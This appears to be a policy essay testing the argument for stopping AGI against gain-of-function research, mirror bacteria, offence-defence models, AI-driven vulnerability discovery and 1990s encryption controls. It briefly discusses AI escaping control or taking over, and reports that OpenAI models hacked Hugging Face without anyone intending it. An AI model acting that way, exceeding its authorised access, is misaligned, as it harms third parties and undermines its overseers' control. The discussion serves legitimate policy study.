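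COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, and probably two or three times as many. Its origin is unresolved. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that research was the more likely source. That June an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information the group requested.

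The pandemic can't settle the dispute about the research while the virus's origin is unknown. Proof of a laboratory accident would considerably raise the estimated risk, but it wouldn't show whether someone had altered the virus or had caught a natural one while collecting or storing it. If the virus came from animals, it would be an example of the danger that surveillance is meant to detect.

After years of investigation by governments and scientists, nobody can say for sure whether a laboratory was responsible for the COVID-19 pandemic. So a government that tried to deter careless work by threatening punishment would often not know whom to punish.

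### Why the critics don't ask for force

The spread premise is fairly strong for this research. The ferret papers are public, the equipment keeps getting cheaper, and making a pathogen requires no rare material like enriched uranium. The work still takes skill, and people disagree about whether AI lowers that barrier for novices. The harm is also much less speculative than it was for recombinant DNA, because influenza can cross the world in months, while nobody in 1974 had seen a spliced gene cause an epidemic.

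This research still only half satisfies the ruin premise. The 1.4 billion deaths in Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate would exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but civilization could probably recover, as Europe did after the Black Death.

The leading critics of the research nevertheless ask only for mild measures, and none of them proposes bombing a laboratory in another country. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommends that the government publish its reviews before the work begins, require approval from senior officials, and seek a common international approach. Other advocates of biosafety want a regulator independent of the agencies that fund the research.

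One explanation is that they think people would survive the harm. We can test this with the earlier rule for weighing force and the earlier invented figure of 10 million expected deaths from a war. At the upper estimate of 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, force would have to prevent a little over seven laboratory-years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If the virus had the same 0.1 per cent chance of escaping but would kill all eight billion people, force would have to prevent one and a quarter laboratory-years. At the lower estimate of 2,000 deaths, it would have to prevent 5,000.

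If we count only deaths, the difference between a survivable pandemic and extinction matters less than the uncertainty about how dangerous the research is. The difference becomes decisive for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths alone, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. That person can consistently accept force against AGI and reject it against this research. Anyone else who believes the upper estimate of the danger has to explain why force would be wrong against a laboratory that expects to keep working for ten years.

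There are two good explanations, and neither depends on survival. The first is that milder measures have worked on the laboratories they could reach. Most of those laboratories depend on public money, and the American government stopped experiments in 2014 and again in 2025 just by refusing to pay for them. At the upper estimate, ten laboratories working for ten years would cause 140 million expected deaths. If funding bans and licensing removed 95 per cent of that risk, 7 million expected deaths would remain, and a war that killed 10 million people to prevent them would not be worth fighting. The last-resort premise is therefore false for much of this research, although a government that pays for its own laboratories can ignore an American funding ban.

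The second is that force would work badly even against those laboratories. An attack could release the virus. It would leave most of the knowledge intact, and the surviving scientists could start again in secret, probably in a less safe building. A flu laboratory also looks much like any other, so the attacker might miss it or hit the wrong one. This last problem is less serious for AGI, as long as training one requires a computing cluster that uses as much electricity as a city. The other problems apply to AGI to some extent, since destroying a cluster does not destroy the algorithms, and a government that lost a cluster might hide the next one and hurry more.

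How governments have acted also suggests that the argument's step from danger to force is weak. Since July 2026, official American policy has been that this research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Senior officials in the same administration blame a Chinese laboratory for COVID-19, and so for millions of deaths. They have withdrawn funding and, in the policy's words, encouraged "global cessation", but they have not used force. This may be mainly because China has nuclear weapons, but so do several of the states that an enforcer would have to stop from building AGI.

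## Mirror-image bacteria

In a footnote, the American policy of July 2026 also bars federal agencies from funding the creation of "mirror organisms", which nobody has ever made. A mirror organism would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Biologists fear that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants, and that nobody could ever get rid of it. Mirror bacteria are probably the clearest case of scientists asking the world to give up a technology before it exists because the harm might have no limit.

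### Why handedness matters

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one to match the other. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

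On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just like its ordinary counterpart, but it could endanger other living things because their immune systems might not detect it. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, which would be reversed in a mirror bacterium. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror-image proteins did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it mostly failed to detect mirror bacteria, they could multiply and perhaps kill the host. They might not need to be adapted to a particular host, so one strain could threaten many species.

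The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria either, and many of the microbes that eat or poison other bacteria might also be unable to harm them. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few predators. Mirror bacteria might starve, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would be a handicap, but they think there are enough nutrients with no handedness to sustain the bacteria.

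*Confronting risks of mirror life* says that lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, cannot be ruled out. Such harm would be unbounded and irreversible. Unlike the case against modified maize, this one gives a mechanism and supports it with independent evidence about immune systems. But the evidence comes from molecules, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. Michael Kay, one of the article's co-authors, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The ruin premise is therefore plausible here, but unproven.

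### The warning of December 2024

Warnings about mirror life predate the article. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) recalled a 1992 letter to *Science* which pointed out that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and advised anyone who hoped to synthesise life to consider this in detail first. Hardly anyone took the advice. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that when WIRED asked the geneticist George Church about mirror germs in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

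Church and 37 other scientists signed the 2024 article. Two of his co-signatories wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology they now wanted to prevent. Most had begun as sceptics. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, because people seldom exaggerate the case against their own research.

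They judged the capability to be at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives the same timeline.

Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want research with that goal banned, and they want funders to declare that they won't pay for it. They would prevent anyone from producing the most critical precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, and suggest monitoring purchases of key materials. They ask for no new restrictions on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They also suggest open, international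 research on how to detect mirror bacteria and how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, without making any of the bacteria.

This is stricter than the approach at Asilomar, where biologists relied partly on weakened bacteria. Adamala and colleagues reject weakened mirror bacteria because somebody could copy them without the safeguards. They also doubt that defences would be enough. According to Hanks in The Debrief, the technical report published with the article says that releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

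The earlier calculation about pauses supports them. Suppose the benefits are worth 1, rather than the 100 assumed for recombinant DNA, and a pause for testing still loses 2. A permanent ban then loses 1, while a pause loses at least 2 even if the tests are perfect. People needn't find out exactly how dangerous something is before giving it up if they would lose very little by doing so.

### Where to draw the line

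John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the article, told *Nature* in 2025 that pretty much everyone agreed mirror life was a very bad idea. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium that year. According to United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

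*Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) records that scientists discussed the danger at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025. Further meetings followed in Manchester and Washington. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund was behind several of these discussions. It asked the National Academies to hold the Washington workshop, and it supports the staff of an international group that is drafting policy recommendations under the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Smith, who spoke for the fund at the workshop, also signed the 2024 article. The meetings are therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than their number suggests, though this is no reason to distrust the science.

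Some scientists think the warning is premature. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington compared a ban to banning the transistor because of worries about cybercrime 30 years later. He was in effect objecting that the argument for a ban proves too much. But the comparison is poor, because the transistor had enormous uses that nothing else could serve, and cybercrime doesn't threaten to kill most of the species on Earth.

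Others object to the breadth of the proposed limits. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against sweeping restrictions on studying them. An expert roundtable held by the British government in January 2025 called for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can replicate itself, according to the government's *Mirror life*. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, at a debate in Geneva, preferred narrow red lines to global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. An American workshop described in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) set aside whether anyone should ever do such work and discussed how governance could develop along with it.

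The dispute is mostly about whether to forbid the steps just before the creation of a mirror-image bacterium. Forbidding only the finished organism would let a laboratory legally come within one step of making it, but forbidding the earlier steps too might block useful medicine. The same problem is much worse for AI. A bacterium either replicates or doesn't, but nobody knows at what point a more capable AI system could escape control, and the systems just short of that point may be the most valuable.

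Few binding rules exist so far. 虎嗅网 reported that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life. The American policy covers federally funded research, and a large company or a very rich person could afford half a billion dollars. For now, the halt depends mainly on scientists not wanting to do the work and funders not wanting to pay for it.

### What makes a voluntary stop feasible

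Hardly anyone thinks it absurd to stop this research in advance. So if critics of the proliferation argument mean that a speculative danger never justifies giving up a technology, they are wrong. The possibility of unlimited harm can be reason enough, even when experts can't estimate its probability.

But the scientists are asking people to give up almost nothing. Suppose that a ban on mirror bacteria would mean forgoing treatments that could have saved 1,000 lives, that enforcing it does no harm, and that the worst case is eight billion deaths. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of that outcome by as little as one in eight million. With the earlier figure of 50 million lives forgone, even a voluntary halt to AGI would have to lower the risk by about one in 160. A person can therefore reasonably support a ban on mirror bacteria while having doubts about one on AGI.

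Four circumstances made it easy for biologists to stop:

- Very few laboratories could hope to succeed.
- People would lose little by giving the technology up.
- The warning came many years ahead.
- No army or company was racing to get there.

AGI partly meets the condition about laboratories. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, and governments know who they are. But these companies are already far along, while no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. In both cases the number of capable actors is likely to grow. Ireland reports that the UN board warned in March 2026 that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, widening the range of actors who might attempt it. A voluntary stop among a few laboratories may therefore have to become law before more laboratories can do the work.

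The benefits of mirror bacteria are easier to replace than those of AGI. Mirror bacteria might manufacture mirror-image drugs, but chemists can make those in other ways. Proponents of a halt to AGI suggest substituting AI systems built for particular tasks, such as designing proteins or reading X-rays. These could provide some of what people want from AGI, perhaps a good deal of it in medicine, but not all of it, because much of AGI's economic value would come from being able to do almost any job.

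People have worried about uncontrollable machines since at least the 1950s, so AGI has had more warning than mirror life. But the history of mirror life suggests that early warning isn't enough. The 1992 letter changed very little. The 2024 article had an effect because it explained the danger in detail while the goal was still distant and few people's careers or money depended on it. Detailed arguments about AGI also appeared before today's AI companies existed, but they persuaded fewer of the people able to build it. Some who were persuaded founded companies themselves, hoping to build it more safely.

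AGI clearly fails the last condition. A mirror bacterium would make a terrible weapon for almost any state, since it could infect the attacker's own people and crops. Yudkowsky would say that AGI is no better, because it would kill whoever built it. If everyone believed him, nobody would race. But long before AI becomes that dangerous, each more capable model brings in revenue and may help an army, whereas a partly built mirror bacterium earns nothing. A company that stopped would lose money immediately to avoid a danger that its rivals may not believe in. Unsurprisingly, AI companies and governments have so far committed to much less than a halt.

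The circumstances that let biologists stop are largely missing for AGI, which gives the last-resort premise some support. That doesn't establish the premise, because a treaty with inspections might still hold people to a restraint they would otherwise be tempted to abandon.

### If one state refused

Suppose every country except one banned mirror life, and the remaining country funded a programme to create it. Other governments would have years to try persuasion, sanctions and controls on the necessary materials, and they could offer the scientists other work. If all this failed, the proliferation argument would imply that they should destroy the laboratory.

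None of the scientists who signed the warning has proposed that, but it is not plainly absurd. Unlike an attack on a flu laboratory, an attack on a laboratory still trying to create mirror bacteria could not release the organism, because it would not exist yet.

Suppose sanctions have failed and the programme has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the bacterium has a 50 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 1 per cent. An attack that halved it would prevent 40 million expected deaths, four times the 10 million expected from a war in the earlier example. If an escape had only a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the attack would prevent 4 million expected deaths and would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the chance that an escape would kill everyone, which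 Kay says nobody can yet estimate.

A defender of the argument can therefore accept force in this case, just as Yudkowsky accepts the attack on Osirak. But the target would be one known programme in one country, and most of the world would support the attack. A pivotal act, by contrast, would stop everyone, including people who had broken no agreement because none existed.

States usually refuse less openly than this. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Russia was holding up a UN attempt to regulate autonomous weapons. A day later, governments agreed to begin drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. Autonomous weapons help the states that have them, so those states have a reason to delay. Few states would have such a reason to resist restrictions on mirror bacteria, but many would have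 one to resist restrictions on AGI, unless they came to believe that they could not control it.

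## Whether defence can keep up as a capability spreads

If people had a good defence against mirror bacteria, the bacteria would be less frightening and it would matter less how many laboratories could make them. The same is true of any dangerous capability, which is why the proliferation argument needs its defence premise. Testing that premise means comparing how hard it is to use a technology to cause harm with how hard it is to prevent or limit that harm. Scholars of war call the relationship between the two the offence-defence balance.

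### Cost, speed and luck

The usual measure of the balance between attack and defence is relative cost. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. Speed matters too, since a cheap defence is useless if it arrives after the attack. The number of times an attacker has to succeed also matters. After its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

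These measures can conflict. A vaccine may cost far less than an epidemic and still come a year too late. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several more meanings of the term, including the extent of the damage and the incentive to attack. It suggests that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim is to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for people who build defences, but anyone judging the proliferation argument has to ask, because the argument's third premise is false if defenders can keep the harm within limits.

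### When both sides try harder

The balance can also change as both sides put in more effort. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe analyse this for software flaws known to an attacker but not to the defender.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect to have

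*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws to use. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search for flaws, they rarely find the same ones at first, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws, and more searching leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. Once the defender has found them all, the attacker gains nothing by searching more. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for armies. A wall along half a border is worth little because invaders can go round it, as the Germans went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. A wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much.

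The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that attackers and defenders search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. If those tools ever let defenders find most flaws faster than programmers create them, Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would decisively favour defence.

But the model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to write a patch and users have to install it. Let *r* be the share of the flaws they find that defenders fix in time. If each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker is left with

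*x* × (1 − *rx*/*N*).

If *r* is 0.8, the attacker's total peaks at about 31 of the 100 flaws and falls to 20 when both sides have found them all. If *r* is 0.4, the total rises all the way to 60. Defenders who fix less than half of the flaws they find never reach the phase that favours defence, however good their tools for finding flaws.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a more elaborate model that also treats discovery and repair as separate investments. In this model, the attacker gives up only when the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold, so a defender who repairs half as fast must discover twice as fast.

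The value of *r* varies widely between organisations. Google can search its own code and patch it quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, are more worried about the many firms that run old software and neglect security. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such firms have been fairly safe so far because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough that these firms become worth attacking too. The same technology could then favour defenders at Google and attackers at a small hospital.

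### Missiles and the missing wall

The pattern of attack first and defence later depends on the defender being able to cover every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for a warship that relies on shooting down incoming missiles. In the model they use, the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among *A* missiles, and each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target. If every surviving missile hits the ship, the expected number of hits is

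*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, 4 per cent of the missiles get through on average. An attack with ten missiles lands 0.4 hits on average, and an attack with a hundred lands 4. The damage grows when both sides build more, even if the defender keeps two interceptors for every missile. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

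A ship might survive one hit, but a city would not survive a nuclear warhead. With the same numbers, and if the interceptors fail independently, the chance that at least one missile gets through is 34 per cent for ten missiles and 98 per cent for a hundred. To get the chance below 1 per cent for a hundred missiles, the defender would need six interceptors per missile, and the attacker could then build more missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that heavy investment in defences against weapons of mass destruction never produced an impermeable one.

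### Toner's case for using the delay

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that technology that could cause catastrophe and favours attackers should not spread. It proposes tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain the most dangerous AI models, and building in safeguards against misuse. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people would try, and that one attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she doubts that anyone can indefinitely stop such AI from spreading.

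Her reason is that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls quickly, even while the best models become more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. By one estimate, training it took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

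A government that cares only about the most advanced AI can watch a few enormous computing clusters, but one that wants to keep everyone below a fixed level has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

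This is a serious problem for any permanent ban that relies on restricting computing power. MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research would help, but it would require supervising what people study. Michael O'Hanlon makes a similar point about verification in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, arguing that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive facilities that make older weapons easier to control.

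Toner would use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. While access is still limited, governments and firms can learn from the leading companies' models what criminals will soon be able to do, and prepare for it. For computer security, they could help power and water companies rebuild their defences and plan for recovery after an attack. For biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many germs. Short restrictions on access would lengthen the buffer, and so would earlier forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

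Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they take effect. Screening DNA orders makes an attack harder to attempt, masks reduce the chance that an attempt infects people, and hospital care limits the damage afterwards. A society need not rely on any one of these measures, because attackers who have the advantage at one stage may still be stopped at another.

Toner doesn't promise that preparation will be enough. If AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short, or several new dangers may arrive together. Somebody could also find a way to greatly improve models that are already public, which would leave no buffer. She has shown that lasting restrictions will be hard to maintain, but not that defence will work.

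She also says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to those. Her argument is therefore a reply to people who fear what terrorists would do with AI, and Yudkowsky, who fears the AGI itself, could accept nearly all of it.

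### How long the delay lasts

The best guide to the length of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented hardware. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap is wider in computer security. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

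These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk since May, but in each the gap is a matter of months. The useful buffer may be somewhat longer for defenders who get access to a model before its release. It is also longer when the danger depends on running a large model on a laptop, which Toner thought often took a couple of years to become possible.

A few months is enough for some defences but far too short for others. The ratings agency Moody's found in October 2026 that organisations typically take three months to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A careful firm can therefore finish in time, but a careless one, or one that can't switch off its machines to update them, will not.

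### Computer security in 2026

Anthropic tried something close to Toner's plan in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at finding software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair important software before such models became common. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that defenders such as Mozilla may have needed only a few weeks' lead.

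The American government was less confident. In June it banned access to Mythos worldwide for fear of attacks, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

Outsiders can measure what happened to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, but not the whole effect, because partners such as Microsoft can fix their own software without telling anyone. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

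| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had already said in its first update on the project that people couldn't check, report and repair flaws as fast as the models found them.

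Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes and accused Glasswing of overwhelming maintainers with unimpressive findings. One maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports about his program curl and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

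KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two counts differ because Garrity used only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure. KIberblick nevertheless agrees that the burden has fallen on maintainers. In its own much smaller project, it checks every finding before reporting it, and it says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported. That suggests careful checking could raise *r* a good deal, though it is slow.

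The 12 per cent isn't a direct estimate of *r*, because many of the reports were recent, patches take time, and a patch helps only the users who install it. Attackers also don't know about most of these flaws yet. VulnCheck knew of only two attacks in the wild among 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Still, flaws have clearly been found faster than they have been fixed, and while this continues, better tools can go on helping attackers. Publishing a fix is also risky. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an open-weight model has turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

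In August, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a public letter urging companies to use the "defenders' window". The signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic sell the tools they recommend, but Toner, who sells no such product, gives similar advice.

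The most serious case so far concerns the mathematics behind encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

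A weakness of this kind is worse than an ordinary software flaw in one respect, because it affects everyone who relies on the same mathematics. But a defence already exists in newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will have to do the same, and the slow ones will again be the most exposed. The new standards also can't protect messages that somebody copied under the old encryption.

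Testing can help defenders most before anyone depends on a system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used Mythos to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The discovery affected no system in use. An attacker who had found the same weakness ten years later might have kept it secret.

### Biology in 2026

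The evidence that AI helps attackers is weaker in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because people can know what to do in a laboratory without being able to do it. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The mid-2025 models were also well over a year old by December 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

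Company tests had suggested the opposite. Toner quotes OpenAI's 2025 judgement that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The two findings are compatible if a model can give someone the right knowledge but that person still fails at the lab work, a difficulty that may not last.

If AI does lower the barrier, defenders will find it harder to catch up than in computer security. Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles and safer buildings take much longer, so governments would have to start before a dangerous model appeared. Having the better AI may not help enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with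 a weaker one.

The history of vaccines supports this concern about speed. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which were designed quickly, did not reach people outside trials for almost a year, and by then more than a million people had died. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case of the disease was in 1977.

In another respect, vaccines favour the defender more than patches do. An attacker can look for the one hospital that hasn't updated its computers, but a germ can spread only if it keeps reaching people it can infect. A single infection need not become a catastrophe, and defenders don't have to protect everyone. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once more than two thirds of the population is immune. Masks and clean air also reduce transmission, and they can work against a germ that nobody has seen before. That is a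 good reason to prepare them first, since a vaccine for an unknown germ can't be ready in advance.

### Attack has had the advantage before

In the 1490s French cannon broke down Italian castle walls that had been built to resist ladders and catapults. Within a few decades engineers were building low, thick fortifications that could withstand bombardment, and sieges became slow again. Defence caught up, but too late to protect the people in the first castles attacked.

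Defence has not caught up with nuclear missiles, which have been able to cross oceans since the late 1950s. No country can reliably stop a large attack. The defence premise has therefore been true of these missiles for more than sixty years, while the number of nuclear states has grown to nine. Governments have relied instead on the threat of retaliation and on control of the material needed to make bombs. These measures could still fail, but they show that people can have other options when they lack a reliable defence.

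So a defender of the proliferation argument cannot set AGI apart just by showing that it would favour attackers. Nuclear missiles also favour attackers, and a new pandemic virus may too, for at least its first year. The argument also depends on the ruin premise and the last-resort premise being true of AGI. An AI that attacked on its own initiative would change the question, because threats of punishment are meant for people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had already hacked the company Hugging Face in July without anyone intending it.

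## Strong cryptography and the internet

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It has spread further than any other technology that critics cite as a counterexample to the proliferation argument. Billions of people now use encryption designed to keep out even governments, mostly without noticing, and some terrorists use it too. American officials spent much of the 1990s trying to prevent its spread. They failed, but the disaster some of them predicted did not follow.

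### Why officials treated encryption as a weapon

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would need the following times.

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years |
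| 80 bits | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | about 10^22 years |

A thousand such machines could break a 56-bit key within a day, but they would still need 38,000 years for an 80-bit key.

Until the 1970s, strong ciphers were used mainly by armies, spies and diplomats. The American government wanted to go on reading foreign messages, so it classed encryption as a munition. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the laws governing the export of rocket launchers also applied to encryption software. Americans could encrypt whatever they liked within the country, but they needed a licence to sell the software abroad or even to offer it free on the internet.

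Officials generally let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Leading cryptographers concluded in 1996 that such keys offered "virtually no protection", according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). The limit also weakened products sold inside the United States, because companies did not want to make two versions.

Officials did not expect to stop encryption for good. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that the country needed a new cryptography policy. It found that the two main purposes of the export controls were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they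 would gradually lose some of their ability to listen in on communications.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Officials feared it would defeat wiretaps and persuaded AT&T to use a new government system built around a microchip called Clipper instead. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented Clipper as a voluntary way to protect honest people's privacy without shielding criminals. The administration did not propose to ban other encryption, but it would not say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

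The system relied on key escrow, which meant that the government kept a copy of every chip's key. It worked in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key. Two agencies each held one part of that key, and neither part was any use without the other.
2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its permanent key and added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It encrypted this package again, with a key common to all the chips, and sent it at the start of the call.
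4. Agents with a court order recorded the call and the package. They read the serial number, obtained the two parts of the permanent key, recovered the session key and decrypted the conversation.

Because a criminal might send a false package, the receiving chip checked the package before decrypting anything. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that this check was weak. The receiving chip lacked the sender's permanent key, so it could test only the package's checksum, not whether the package contained the real session key. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random packages until one passed. The caller could then use the government's strong cipher, and agents would recover nothing useful.

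NIST, the government's standards agency, pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that Blaze's trick did not weaken anyone's privacy, and that a 28-minute search was too slow for starting a phone call. It added that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the message a second time. This was true, but it was a more damaging criticism of Clipper than Blaze's, because it meant that criminals could evade the system without any skill.

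Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. Only AT&T ever produced a complete product with the chip, and each unit cost more than $1,000.

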